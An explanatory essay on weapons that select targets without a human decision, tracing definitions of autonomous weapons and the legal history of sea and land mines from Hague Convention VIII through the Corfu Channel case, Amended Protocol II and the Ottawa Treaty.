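# Automated weapons before AI, and when autonomy changes what kind of thing a weapon is

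## What it means for a weapon to choose its own target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack a target with no further human action. Armed forces used weapons of this general sort long before modern AI. Land mines explode under whoever steps on them, and automatic guns on warships fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much these older cases settle. The argument from precedent is that AI weapons raise no new moral issue, because accepted weapons already strike targets that no person picked out. Whether that argument works depends first on what it means to pick out a target.

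Suppose an enemy attack kills the driver of an army truck on a country road. The attacker might be a rifleman who watches the truck approach, judges that the driver is a soldier, aims and fires. Or it might be a pilot many kilometres away who sees the truck as a mark on a radar screen and launches a missile towards it. Near the road, the missile switches on its seeker (the sensor and processor that find and track a target) and steers into the vehicle it detects there. Or an engineer might have buried an anti-vehicle mine in the road a week earlier, and the truck's weight sets it off.

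The rifleman chose the driver, the place and the moment. The pilot chose the truck, but the seeker determined which object the missile hit, and it might have hit a farmer's lorry if one had been in view. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, explain that pilots guard against this by launching so that only the intended target will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. The engineer chose a stretch of road and a kind of object, anything heavy enough to set off the mine, without knowing who would come along or when. In ordinary speech, nobody chose this driver, and the mine did not choose him the way the rifleman did.

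### The broad definition

Military and legal texts mostly use "select and engage" where ordinary speech has "choose". The US Department of Defense (DoD) directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. To engage is to apply force, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a general description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar track, and strikes when the two match, so neither word implies thought. The mine in the road has about the crudest profile possible, which is enough weight on a plate.

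The DoD counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This wording differs from the department's 2012 directive only in dropping "human" before "operator", which the department defines as a person (Human Rights Watch 2023). The ICRC's definition is much the same. Its president, Peter Maurer, said in a 2021 speech that these weapons are distinct because "they fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user" (Defense One 2021). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026) calls this family of definitions the standard view. The definition that government experts agreed for lethal systems at UN talks in 2026 largely follows it.

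A mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. An engineer activates it by arming it, the pressure of a wheel selects the target, and the explosion engages that target. A missile interceptor fits too, since it fires when its radar picks up an object whose speed and course match the profile of an incoming missile. It still counts as autonomous if a sailor watches the screen and can switch it off, because the DoD expressly includes such weapons, which it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC lists mines, ship-defence guns and the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles as autonomous weapons already in use. The DoD leaves mines outside the scope of its directive, but this is an administrative choice, and nothing in the wording of its definition excludes them.

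The pilot's missile is harder to classify. The DoD calls it semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the truck before launch, and tactics and procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only that truck. The label therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile as well as on how it is built. An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, describes a difficult case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, the directive doesn't make clear whether an operator has selected those targets.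 The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

Scharre and Horowitz objected early on to any definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons. They reasoned that if a homing missile counts, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the debate is unwarranted. They preferred to ask whether a human had decided to hit those specific targets. That test excludes the homing missile. It does much less to exclude the mine, because the person who lays it has made no such decision. Scharre and Horowitz instead set mines aside because they are simple, predictable and stay where someone put them. Those may well be good reasons for treating mines differently, but they don't concern who selects the target.

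### Definitions that demand more

Other definitions are much stricter. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, it said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. No mine, ship gun or homing missile understands what a commander is trying to achieve, so the declaration did little to limit Britain's weapons. The ministry has since replaced that document with a less strict one.

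The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard worked out a fuller version in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). On their account, the weapon must be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change the rules that take it from one state to the next, as a program does when it learns. Its users must deploy it to exert physical force on a person or an object, and it must be able to identify, select or attack the target by itself. A weapon can meet this definition with or without human supervision. A pressure mine would presumably not meet it, since a plate and a detonator pursue no goal, but a ship gun whose computer keeps revising its estimate of a missile's path might.

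Lundgren and Wood criticize both families of definitions, though their objections are not equally strong. They point out that the broad definition, read literally, includes combat dogs and, if an army counts as a single system, human soldiers. It also depends on what a weapon can do, so a broken weapon might escape regulation that should cover it. They fix both problems with a few extra words in their own base definition, which covers only "machine-based" systems and what these can do "if properly functioning".

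The more serious complaint is that the definition is too broad. A category that includes both landmines and missile-armed drones gives a regulator little information about either. Lundgren and Wood argue that the definition would even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them tailored propaganda. That example is weak, because if engaging a target means applying force to it, as the ICRC holds, sending a message does not qualify. The general complaint still holds, though Lundgren and Wood concede that a broad definition is useful for stating basic norms about human control.

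Lundgren and Wood argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition gives odd results. An armed drone would not count as an autonomous weapon while its orders were only to carry out reconnaissance, but a self-driving car would count while an insurgent was using it to ram the gates of a base. Weapons that jam radios or attack software would never count. Lundgren and Wood also take "agent" to mean a being that can bear responsibility, and conclude that the definition covers only science fiction. This seems too quick, because computer scientists routinely call a program an agent if it senses its surroundings and acts on them, and plenty of existing machines do that. Lundgren and Wood add that a definition requiring weapons to learn in the field would make every autonomous weapon illegal from the outset, but in Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, a weapon's ability to rewrite its own rules is optional.

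Lundgren and Wood want a starting definition that does not settle in advance whether these weapons are legal or whether they exist. The old British definition prejudges their existence, since it let the government disown a class of weapon that hardly anyone else defined that way. Lundgren and Wood propose starting with the broad definition and adding whatever the question at hand requires: which functions the machine performs alone, whether it attacks people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it learns. This is a sensible way to weigh precedents because it includes both the mine and the interceptor and focuses on the features on which they differ.

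### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Calling the old weapons "automatic" would not clearly separate them from the new ones. Scharre and Horowitz write that there are "no clear boundaries" between automatic, automated and autonomous systems, and that people disagree about where a given system belongs. They report that people tend to use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, as in a toaster or a tripwire, and "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers keep "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, and whose behaviour nobody could predict directly by reading the code.

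It is hard to say when a weapon becomes autonomous, partly because complexity grows in small steps. A designer can add a second sensor to a mine, then a counter that lets three vehicles pass before it explodes, then a program that compares engine noise with a stored recording, and no single step plainly turns the mine into a different sort of device. The word "autonomous" also covers three questions that Scharre and Horowitz separate: how complex the machine is, what task it performs, and what control a person has over it. Specialists call a person who must act before each engagement "in the loop", one who watches and can intervene "on the loop", and one who can do neither "out of the loop". The answers to the three questions vary independently. A mine and a toaster, for example, both work by a simple switch with no human in the loop, and the difference in danger comes entirely from the task.

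It can be hard even to say whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. Its commander can turn it off, so perhaps he is on the loop, but the running gun picks targets faster than he could follow, and the entry classes it as out of the loop. Policy can also change a machine's class. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

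Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but they distinguish firmly between machines, which only "execute processes", and people, who make choices. When engineers call a weapon autonomous, they mean that it carries out a task without someone directing it at the time. Philosophers use the same word for self-government, the capacity to act on one's own reasons. Anyone who moves from the engineers' sense to the philosophers' without justifying the move leaves out the step that most needs defending.

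### The rules and the moral categories

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has general rules that apply to every weapon, however autonomous. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Whether something is a lawful target can change by the hour. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it serves that use. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A pilot may therefore have to hold fire while the vehicle passes through a crowded market, even if it is a lawful target. Attackers must also take precautions, which are feasible steps to spare civilians and to warn them.

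These rules bind people. The ICRC reasons that because someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, they must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The rifleman had to judge only one driver, but the engineer must judge in advance whether it would be lawful to strike any vehicle that may use the road until somebody digs up the mine.

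Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers therefore have to distinguish an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use of a lawful one. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a village carries out an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal circumstances of its use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

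Moral judgement makes a similar division but adds a third possibility, which the law of weapons does not provide for. People may judge a weapon acceptable, so that any wrong lies in how someone uses it. They may judge it wrong in itself, however carefully it is used, as many people judge chemical and biological weapons. Or they may conclude that it is an agent and not a weapon, because it acts for its own reasons and could itself be to blame. *Warfare* imagines a machine that weighs the merits of its actions, and asks why anyone else should answer for what it does. It concludes that no such machine exists and that today's systems, including those that select their targets, are "tools wielded by operators". A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because none could foresee or control what the machine did. Such a gap would not by itself prove that the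 machine is an agent, since a tool can also be unpredictable.

A weapon can be banned and still be just a weapon. Most states have outlawed anti-personnel mines because of what they did to civilians, and blame for the mines' attacks was still thought to lie with the people who laid them. Nor does a ban show that a weapon is wrong in itself, since governments may ban one because milder limits on its use have failed. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could fire on their own under human supervision. Mines and these systems both meet the broad definition, but states have treated them in nearly opposite ways. The argument from precedent therefore has to identify the feature that made some older target-selecting weapons acceptable and show that an AI weapon has it too.

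## Mines before the ban: the first rules for weapons set off by their victims

The first treaty rules for weapons that go off without anyone deciding to fire them date from 1907 and concern sea mines. Specialists call such mines victim-activated because the presence, proximity or contact of a ship, vehicle or person sets them off. A command-detonated mine, by contrast, explodes only when a person decides to fire it. Many of the rules concern particular parts of the mine, so they are hard to understand without knowing roughly how one works.

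### From laying to explosion

The classic contact mine is a steel case that holds explosive and enough air to float, with a cable running down to a heavy anchor. The U.S. Navy training manual *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes what happens after a crew drops one overboard. The anchor separates from the case, floods and sinks to the seabed, and the cable holds the case at a depth the crew set beforehand. The mine can't explode yet, because the detonator sits clear of the booster, a small charge that sets off the main one. Seawater then dissolves a washer that was blocking a piston, and water pressure drives the piston inwards, pushing the detonator into the booster.

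The mine is now armed. Fragile horns stick out of the case, each with a glass vial of acid inside. If a hull hits a horn hard enough, the vial breaks, the acid reaches the plates of a battery cell, and the cell produces enough current to fire the detonator. Wadlow (2019) dates this chemical horn to 1868 and automatic depth-setting to 1886, and notes that navies first laid mines on a very large scale in the First World War. Moored mines with horns are still in service. Sutton's *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (2026) lists one among Iran's stocks, along with much more sophisticated types.

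A pressure landmine needs fewer parts. In one American anti-tank design, a wheel presses on the top of the mine, the load snaps a small pin, and a spring flips over and drives a striker into the detonator. This takes between 120 and 250 kilograms, so someone walking over the mine will not normally set it off, but a loaded farm cart could. The American M14 anti-personnel mine needs only about 9 kilograms (Military Periscope, *M14 anti-personnel mine*), less than the weight of a two-year-old child.

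People decide only whether to lay a mine, where and when, and what kind to use. Later sea mines gave the people laying them more to decide. Influence mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. Some mines release a homing torpedo instead of exploding where they lie. The Navy manual describes clocks that can delay arming by up to 100 days, sterilizers that disable a mine after a chosen period, and counters that let a set number of ships pass before the mine explodes. The acoustic mechanisms it describes fire only when a sound builds up at roughly the rate of an approaching ship, so a distant explosion or a school of porpoises does not set them off. These features narrow the target profile, but according to the manual, independent mines, which need no human intervention once armed, cannot distinguish a hostile vessel from a friendly one.

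Engineers knew how to keep a person in the decision. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) describes the controlled mines that the US Army used to defend the coast. A cable ran from each mine to a station on shore, and the mine could not fire until an observer there completed the circuit. Such a minefield was no danger to friendly ships, but it worked only in shallow water near a shore that the army held. A navy could lay contact mines almost anywhere, but they closed the area to both sides. According to the Navy manual, the crew of a shore station could also set the equipment to return the firing signal automatically, which changed the same mines from command-detonated to victim-activated.

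### What the delegates at The Hague regulated

In October 1907, states signed Hague Convention VIII, which covers "automatic submarine contact mines", meaning mines that a ship sets off by touching them. The signatories conceded in the preamble that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" these mines (U.S. State Department text), so they set out to restrict them for the sake of peaceful shipping.

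Article 1 prohibits three things. A navy may not lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". It may not lay anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose. And it may not use torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

The convention does not define control, but for a drifting mine the word can hardly mean a decision to fire. Nobody steers the mine, and the sailor who drops it does not choose which hull will touch it. A crew can at most stay close, keep the mine in sight, warn other ships away and perhaps recover it. The hour starts when they can no longer do these things. Until then the mine may lawfully be live, even though it fires without a human decision.

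The rule for anchored mines supports the same conclusion. An anchored mine may stay live for months without anyone deciding about the ships that pass, but if its cable snaps, it must become harmless at once. Its horns and acid still work, and it is no more or less able to tell a warship from a ferry, but it has left the place that a person chose for it. A torpedo that has run past its target is in a similar position, since the crew aimed it at one ship and it may now hit another. In all three cases the delegates regulated the loss of control over where and for how long a weapon was dangerous, but did not require anyone to decide on the individual target.

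The remaining articles place duties on people and governments. Under Article 2, a state may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A mine laid for any purpose can sink a freighter, so whether it is lawful under this rule depends on why someone laid it. Belligerents must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each power must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid, and must tell its former enemy the positions of any mines it anchored off the enemy's coast.

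These rules were weak, even for 1907. A government could nearly always name a second purpose besides intercepting commercial shipping. States that did not yet have mines of the required design only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also applied only if every belligerent in a war was a party to it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that for this and other reasons the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since, and that its wording does not cover modern influence mines. In the Second World War, American aircraft laid more than 12,000 mines in Japanese shipping routes and harbour approaches, sinking roughly 650 ships. The US Naval History and Heritage Command describes the campaign as an effort to starve the Japanese economy.

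The article nevertheless finds that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Lawyers were still using the convention in April 2026, when Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* applied it to reports that Iran had mined the Strait of Hormuz. *Mined and Blockaded* finds that Iran broke the rules in how it used the mines, though mining a strait is not unlawful in itself. US officials said that small boats had laid the mines in the dark without mapping them and that some had drifted. Iran also gave shipping no proper notice of the danger zones and could not clear the mines. Customary law is a firmer basis for these complaints than the convention, whose all-parties clause makes it uncertain whether it applies. *Mined and Blockaded* cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that the United States broke customary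 law by mining Nicaraguan harbours without giving notice, and in neither case is the complaint that the mines selected their own targets.

The convention is good evidence that states were willing to treat contact mines like other weapons, even though no human decides at the moment of attack. It is weaker evidence that they were right to do so. The preamble suggests that they regulated these mines because they could not agree to give them up, and the convention does not show that they had examined the lack of a human decision and found it morally acceptable.

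### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through a channel that the Royal Navy had swept in 1944 and checked in early 1945. In Albanian waters, off the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The destroyer *Volage* took her in tow and struck another mine, but still brought her back to Corfu. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut the cables of 22 moored contact mines in the same channel. The mines were of a German type and had been laid recently.

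The International Court of Justice, in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, did not determine who had laid the mines. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the judges found the evidence insufficient for so grave a charge. They also refused to assume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in its waters.

The judges inferred from other facts that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. The government kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the coast, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed two to two and a half hours. The experts also tested night visibility at Saranda. On a moonless evening, observers at one of the lookout posts clearly saw and heard a small, low, blacked-out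 motor vessel. When Albania complained to the United Nations about the British minesweeping, it did not protest that somebody had mined its waters.

This knowledge gave Albania a duty to notify shipping and to warn the approaching squadron. A lookout post reported the British ships at about one in the afternoon, almost two hours before the first explosion, but the Albanian authorities did nothing. The court held that Albania was responsible for the explosions and the deaths, and that it owed Britain compensation. The judges voted eleven to five, according to *International Court of Justice* (1949), a note in the journal *International Organization*.

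They based the duty to warn on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on Hague Convention VIII, which applies in wartime. A state could therefore be liable for harm done by a mine it had not laid, if it knew of the danger and could have warned people.

Nobody ever answered for laying the mines that killed 44 men, but this was a gap in the evidence rather than in responsibility. Some crew had put the mines in a shipping channel and could easily foresee what would happen when a ship came through. If the judges had been able to identify those responsible, the fact that the *Saumarez* herself had set off the mine would have been no defence. The judgment concerns the liability of states, so it cannot settle how much blame a particular officer deserved.

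### Landmines: keep watch or make them expire

Treaty rules for landmines came in 1980, with Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, in 1984 defines a mine as a munition set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle, so activation by the victim is part of the weapon's legal definition. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. After the fighting, it required the parties only to "endeavour to reach agreement" on information and help for removing the mines.

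The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) tightened the rules. It extended them to civil wars and made each party to a conflict "responsible for all mines" that it uses. It also defined indiscriminate use as placing mines that are not directed at a military objective, or placing them where the expected harm to civilians would be disproportionate. An engineer breaks the rule by laying mines this way, even if nobody ever steps on one.

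The same general restrictions apply to what the protocol calls "other devices", which include bombs that a person sets off by hand or by remote control. These restrictions don't depend on whether a soldier or the victim triggers the explosion. The distinction matters for anti-personnel mines, which are subject to extra safeguards that replace what a soldier watching the mine might do.

Recording is the most basic safeguard. Whoever lays a minefield by hand must record its position relative to at least two known points, along with the number and type of mines, their fuses, their lifetime and the date of laying. When active hostilities end, the parties must use these records to protect civilians and must give the other side the records for areas they no longer control, although a party may withhold some while enemy troops remain on its territory. Anti-personnel mines must also produce a metal-detector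 signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron. The largely plastic M14 was very hard to detect, and FAS's *M14 / M16 Anti-Personnel (AP) Mines* reports that the remedy was to glue a metal washer to the base.

For anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, the protocol then offers a choice. An army can put the mines inside a marked and fenced area, have soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving, or it can use mines that expire. An expiring mine blows itself up after a set time (self-destruction). As a backup, an essential component such as a battery runs down for good (self-deactivation). The Hague delegates had in effect offered much the same choice for drifting mines, but with a limit of one hour, where the 1996 rules allow months.

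Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance are harder to fence or map. Anti-personnel mines of this kind must always expire. Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an aircraft drops 1,000 such mines and all of them arm, at least 900 must have self-destructed by day 30, leaving at most 100. By day 120, at most one of the 1,000 may still be able to explode when someone steps on it. If 100 remain after day 30 and none self-destructs later, the backup must disable at least 99 of them, so its failure rate can be no higher than 1%.

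All 1,000 mines might be live for the first 30 days. The annex sets no separate limit between day 30 and day 120, so up to 100 could stay live for most of that time. The 99 that are dead by day 120 still contain explosive, and a farmer who finds one cannot tell that its battery is flat. Because the limits are proportions, an army that scatters 100,000 mines could comply and still leave 100 working after 120 days. The limits are also standards for design and construction, which a badly made batch might not meet.

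The limits concern only how long a mine can kill. On day 10 it will explode under a soldier or a child heavy enough to set it off, as an older mine would. For vehicle mines scattered from a distance, the protocol requires expiry features only "to the extent feasible".

### The layer answers for the mine

All these rules assumed that a mine is a lawful weapon and that whoever lays it answers for what it does. That is reasonable for a simple mine. The engineer who buries one in a road does not know who will drive over it, but can be almost certain that it will explode under anything heavy enough, in that spot, for as long as it works. Someone who lays it on a track that villagers use can't plausibly claim surprise when a villager dies. Maps record where the mine is, fences keep civilians away, and timers limit how long the danger lasts, all of which reduce what the layer does not know.

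*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes the 1996 protocol as a model for regulating autonomous weapons. It argues that the protocol regulates the commander's decision to place mines because mines can kill without further human action. A commander who sends out a robotic weapon likewise chooses its mission and area, and can be held responsible for those choices. The comment concludes that "there is no such thing as a fully autonomous weapon", since someone must at least switch it on.

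That conclusion is too hasty. A person who switches on a weapon is answerable for what it does only if they could foresee, at least roughly, what it would do. A simple mine meets this condition. According to the comment, future weapons will improve on mines in other ways, since their users could track them, deactivate them remotely and perhaps rely on them to tell soldiers from civilians. But a weapon that tells soldiers from civilians can make mistakes that its commander may not be able to predict.

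Even with mines, the side that laid them was often accountable only on paper. The 1996 protocol excuses an army from monitoring and clearing its marked minefields if an enemy attack has driven it out of the area. Clearance then falls to whoever controls the area, according to the UN disarmament office's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, and the army that laid the mines only has to hand over records and offer help. Years later, a person who steps on one of those mines may live under a government that never laid any, and the unit that did may no longer exist. Most states eventually decided that rules of this kind were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them outright.

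## The Ottawa Treaty and what it banned

In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel mines altogether. Governments had adopted the 1996 rules on maps, fences and timers only a year and a half earlier. Many states thus accepted a weapon that strikes without a human decision, tried to regulate it and then gave it up. Whether the ban is a precedent for AI weapons depends on which feature of the mine led states to give it up.

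### Why restrictions gave way to a ban

Until the early 1990s, mines had no particularly bad reputation, and armies regarded them as a lawful and useful way to protect a position. Their reputation worsened when the Red Cross and several human rights groups published field hospital records and photographs of people who had lost limbs.

*Anti-landmines Campaign* (Jaksic, 1996) reported that landmines killed or injured more than 200 people a week, or over 10,000 a year, and estimated that 85 to 100 million anti-personnel mines were in the ground in 62 countries. These global figures are rough, especially the number of mines, which can only be a guess because nobody can accurately count unmapped mines.

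According to the ICRC's *Basic Facts*, most victims were civilians who stepped on a mine after the fighting had ended, and in some countries women and children made up more than a third of all casualties. But the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2020) claim that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims even though some data suggested otherwise. More recent counts support the campaigners, and UN News (2025) gives the civilian share for 2024 as 90%. However, these counts also include people hurt by unexploded shells and other remnants of war, so they can't establish whether most mine victims in 1995 were civilians.

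The campaigners based their case on how long the harm lasted as well as how many people it reached. Mines kept farmers off their land and refugees away from their homes for years after a war, while poor governments had to pay for clearance and the lifelong care of people who had lost a leg. The 1996 rules would have shortened the danger if armies had followed them, but many of those laying mines were insurgents or badly run armies that kept no maps.

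The remaining objection was that soldiers needed these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* explains that armies use them to protect troops from an enemy advance or to steer the enemy into a field of fire. The ICRC's 1996 study *Anti-Personnel Landmines* examined the military record of conflicts since 1940 and concluded that professional armies and insurgents had rarely used the mines lawfully, and that the mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Officers with long experience of mine warfare, from eight countries, unanimously endorsed these conclusions at a meeting the ICRC convened that February.

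This was useful evidence for a ban, though weaker than it appears. Few single weapons change the outcome of a war, and a minefield can save a platoon without affecting who wins. The ICRC had also called the meeting itself while campaigning for a ban. Ten officers reviewed the study in 2004 at a summit in Nairobi on ridding the world of mines. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, they found it still valid and added that no circumstances justify using the mines. A conference of the treaty's supporters was unlikely to attract officers who disagreed. Canada led the diplomacy for the ban, but two years after the signing, Friesen (1999) was still trying to determine, in a study for Canada's defence department, whether anti-personnel mines had a significant effect on a modern battlefield.

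*The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines* recounts how the ICRC took its case to the public in 1995, on a scale it had never attempted before. By then more than a thousand organisations were joining the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded in 1992. The diplomats who met in 1995 and 1996 to revise the rules on mines nevertheless agreed only to tighter restrictions. Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian delegate, was so frustrated that he drafted a total ban before the conference ended.

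Canada then invited governments to negotiate outside the United Nations. Only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disagreements. Some 90 countries accepted the final text on 18 September 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text but never joined the treaty, and neither did Russia, China or India. The treaty is therefore much better evidence of what a large group of willing states could agree on than of what the major military powers thought.

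### The definition, word by word

Article 1, in the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Parties also may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so, and they must destroy the ones they have. Because owning such a mine is a breach, the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine determines which weapons a party must give up.

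Article 2 of the Ottawa Treaty, as quoted in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that disables, wounds or kills people.

The 1996 protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near. The ICRC strongly opposed the word "primarily", because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine mainly served some other purpose. The Ottawa text leaves the word out, so it also bans munitions with two purposes if one of them is to explode this way.

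The treaty's definition depends on what a mine was designed to do, which leaves a gap because soldiers can adapt other devices. They might connect a tripwire to a charge that normally needs someone to press a button. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* deals with this by covering mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

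"Exploded by" means that the victim must set off the explosion. If a soldier watches a path and fires a charge when an enemy patrol reaches it, the patrol's presence is the reason for the explosion, but the soldier's decision sets it off. The treaty does not ban such command-detonated charges, even if they are as powerful as a mine and buried in the same place.

The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" covers any kind of trigger, from a pressure plate or tripwire to a heat sensor. It would also cover a mine with a camera and software that recognised human figures, because the mine would be reacting to a person's presence.

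The words "of a person" exclude anti-vehicle mines. Armies often fit these mines with anti-handling devices, which explode if somebody tries to lift or disarm the mine. The victim is then a person, but Article 2 expressly provides that such a device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine. Canada's law limits the term "anti-handling device" to devices that react to tampering or some other intentional disturbance. A device that killed a passer-by who merely walked too close would be hard to fit within the exception.

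Finally, the treaty defines a "mine" as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. A mine dropped by a drone meets this definition once it is lying in a field. A drone that circled overhead and dived at anyone it detected probably would not, although it too would strike because a person was present. A sentry gun that fires at whoever crosses its sector is not a mine either, because a person's approach makes it fire rather than explode. The Ottawa Treaty therefore doesn't directly ban most weapons at issue in the debate about AI, and is relevant to them by analogy.

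### When a person decides to fire

The American army's Spider munition shows how one device can fall on either side of the definition. A soldier places a small unit on the ground with tripwires running out from it. If someone walks into a wire, the unit signals a control station, where an operator decides whether to fire one of the unit's grenades. In this mode Spider is command-detonated and outside the treaty, though it looks like a mine and serves much the same purpose.

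The dispute was over a setting called the battlefield override, which would let the tripwire fire the grenade without a decision by the operator. The grenade and tripwire are the same in both modes, and the legal difference is whether an operator decides to fire after someone trips the wire.

The treaty's wording makes it difficult to argue that an army could own Spider as long as it never switched on the override. If engineers build in a victim-activated mode, they have designed the munition to be exploded by a person, even if the army never uses that mode. Article 1 bans production and possession as well as use. Under the 1996 wording, a government could at least have replied that Spider was primarily designed for an operator. The United States is outside the treaty, so the point would matter most to an ally inside it that wanted to buy the system. A version with no override would be lawful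 for that ally.

The treaty's definition allows the operator to use judgement but doesn't require it. An operator with a clear view could hold fire if a villager touched the wire, which is the main reason to care about having an operator. But if the operator sat in a bunker at night with no view of the ground and fired at every signal, Spider would still be command-detonated, and the villager would be no safer than with a mine. A government that wanted to use the same test for AI weapons would have to add a rule about what the person must know before pressing the button.

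### What was wrong with the mine

People who cite the treaty in arguments about autonomous weapons disagree about why it bans anti-personnel mines. The reason might be that nobody decides to fire, that the mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, that it stays live for years, or that it targets people. Anti-personnel mines usually have all of these features, so the easiest way to separate them is to look at weapons that have only some of them.

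| Weapon | Does someone decide to fire it? | Can it tell soldiers from civilians? | How long might it stay live? | What sets it off? | Ottawa Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anti-personnel mine | No | No | Years | A person | Banned |
| Self-destructing anti-personnel mine | No | No | Days or months | A person | Banned |
| Imagined mine that recognises soldiers | No | To some extent | Any period | A person | Banned |
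| Anti-vehicle mine | No | No | Years | A vehicle | Not covered |
| Command-detonated charge | Yes | The soldier may be able to | As long as a soldier is ready to fire it | A soldier's signal | Not covered |

The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines or sea mines, which can also detonate without a human decision. The negotiators therefore did not treat the lack of a human decision as enough to ban a weapon. It is still part of the rule, because the treaty does not cover a charge that a soldier detonates, even if it is meant to kill people.

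The text gives more support to the explanation that mines were banned because they can't discriminate. The preamble invokes the principle that civilians must be distinguished from combatants, and campaigners constantly said that a mine explodes under a soldier and a child alike. But Article 2 makes no exception for a mine that could tell them apart, and it doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, which can't distinguish an army truck from a bus full of villagers.

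The preamble also deplores the severe consequences of mines for years after they are laid, and these consequences did more than anything else to win support for the ban. Yet the treaty makes no exception for mines that expire on a timer. The omission was fairly clearly deliberate, because the 1996 conference had already tried to separate mines that expire from mines that do not, and frustration with its compromise led to the talks in Ottawa.

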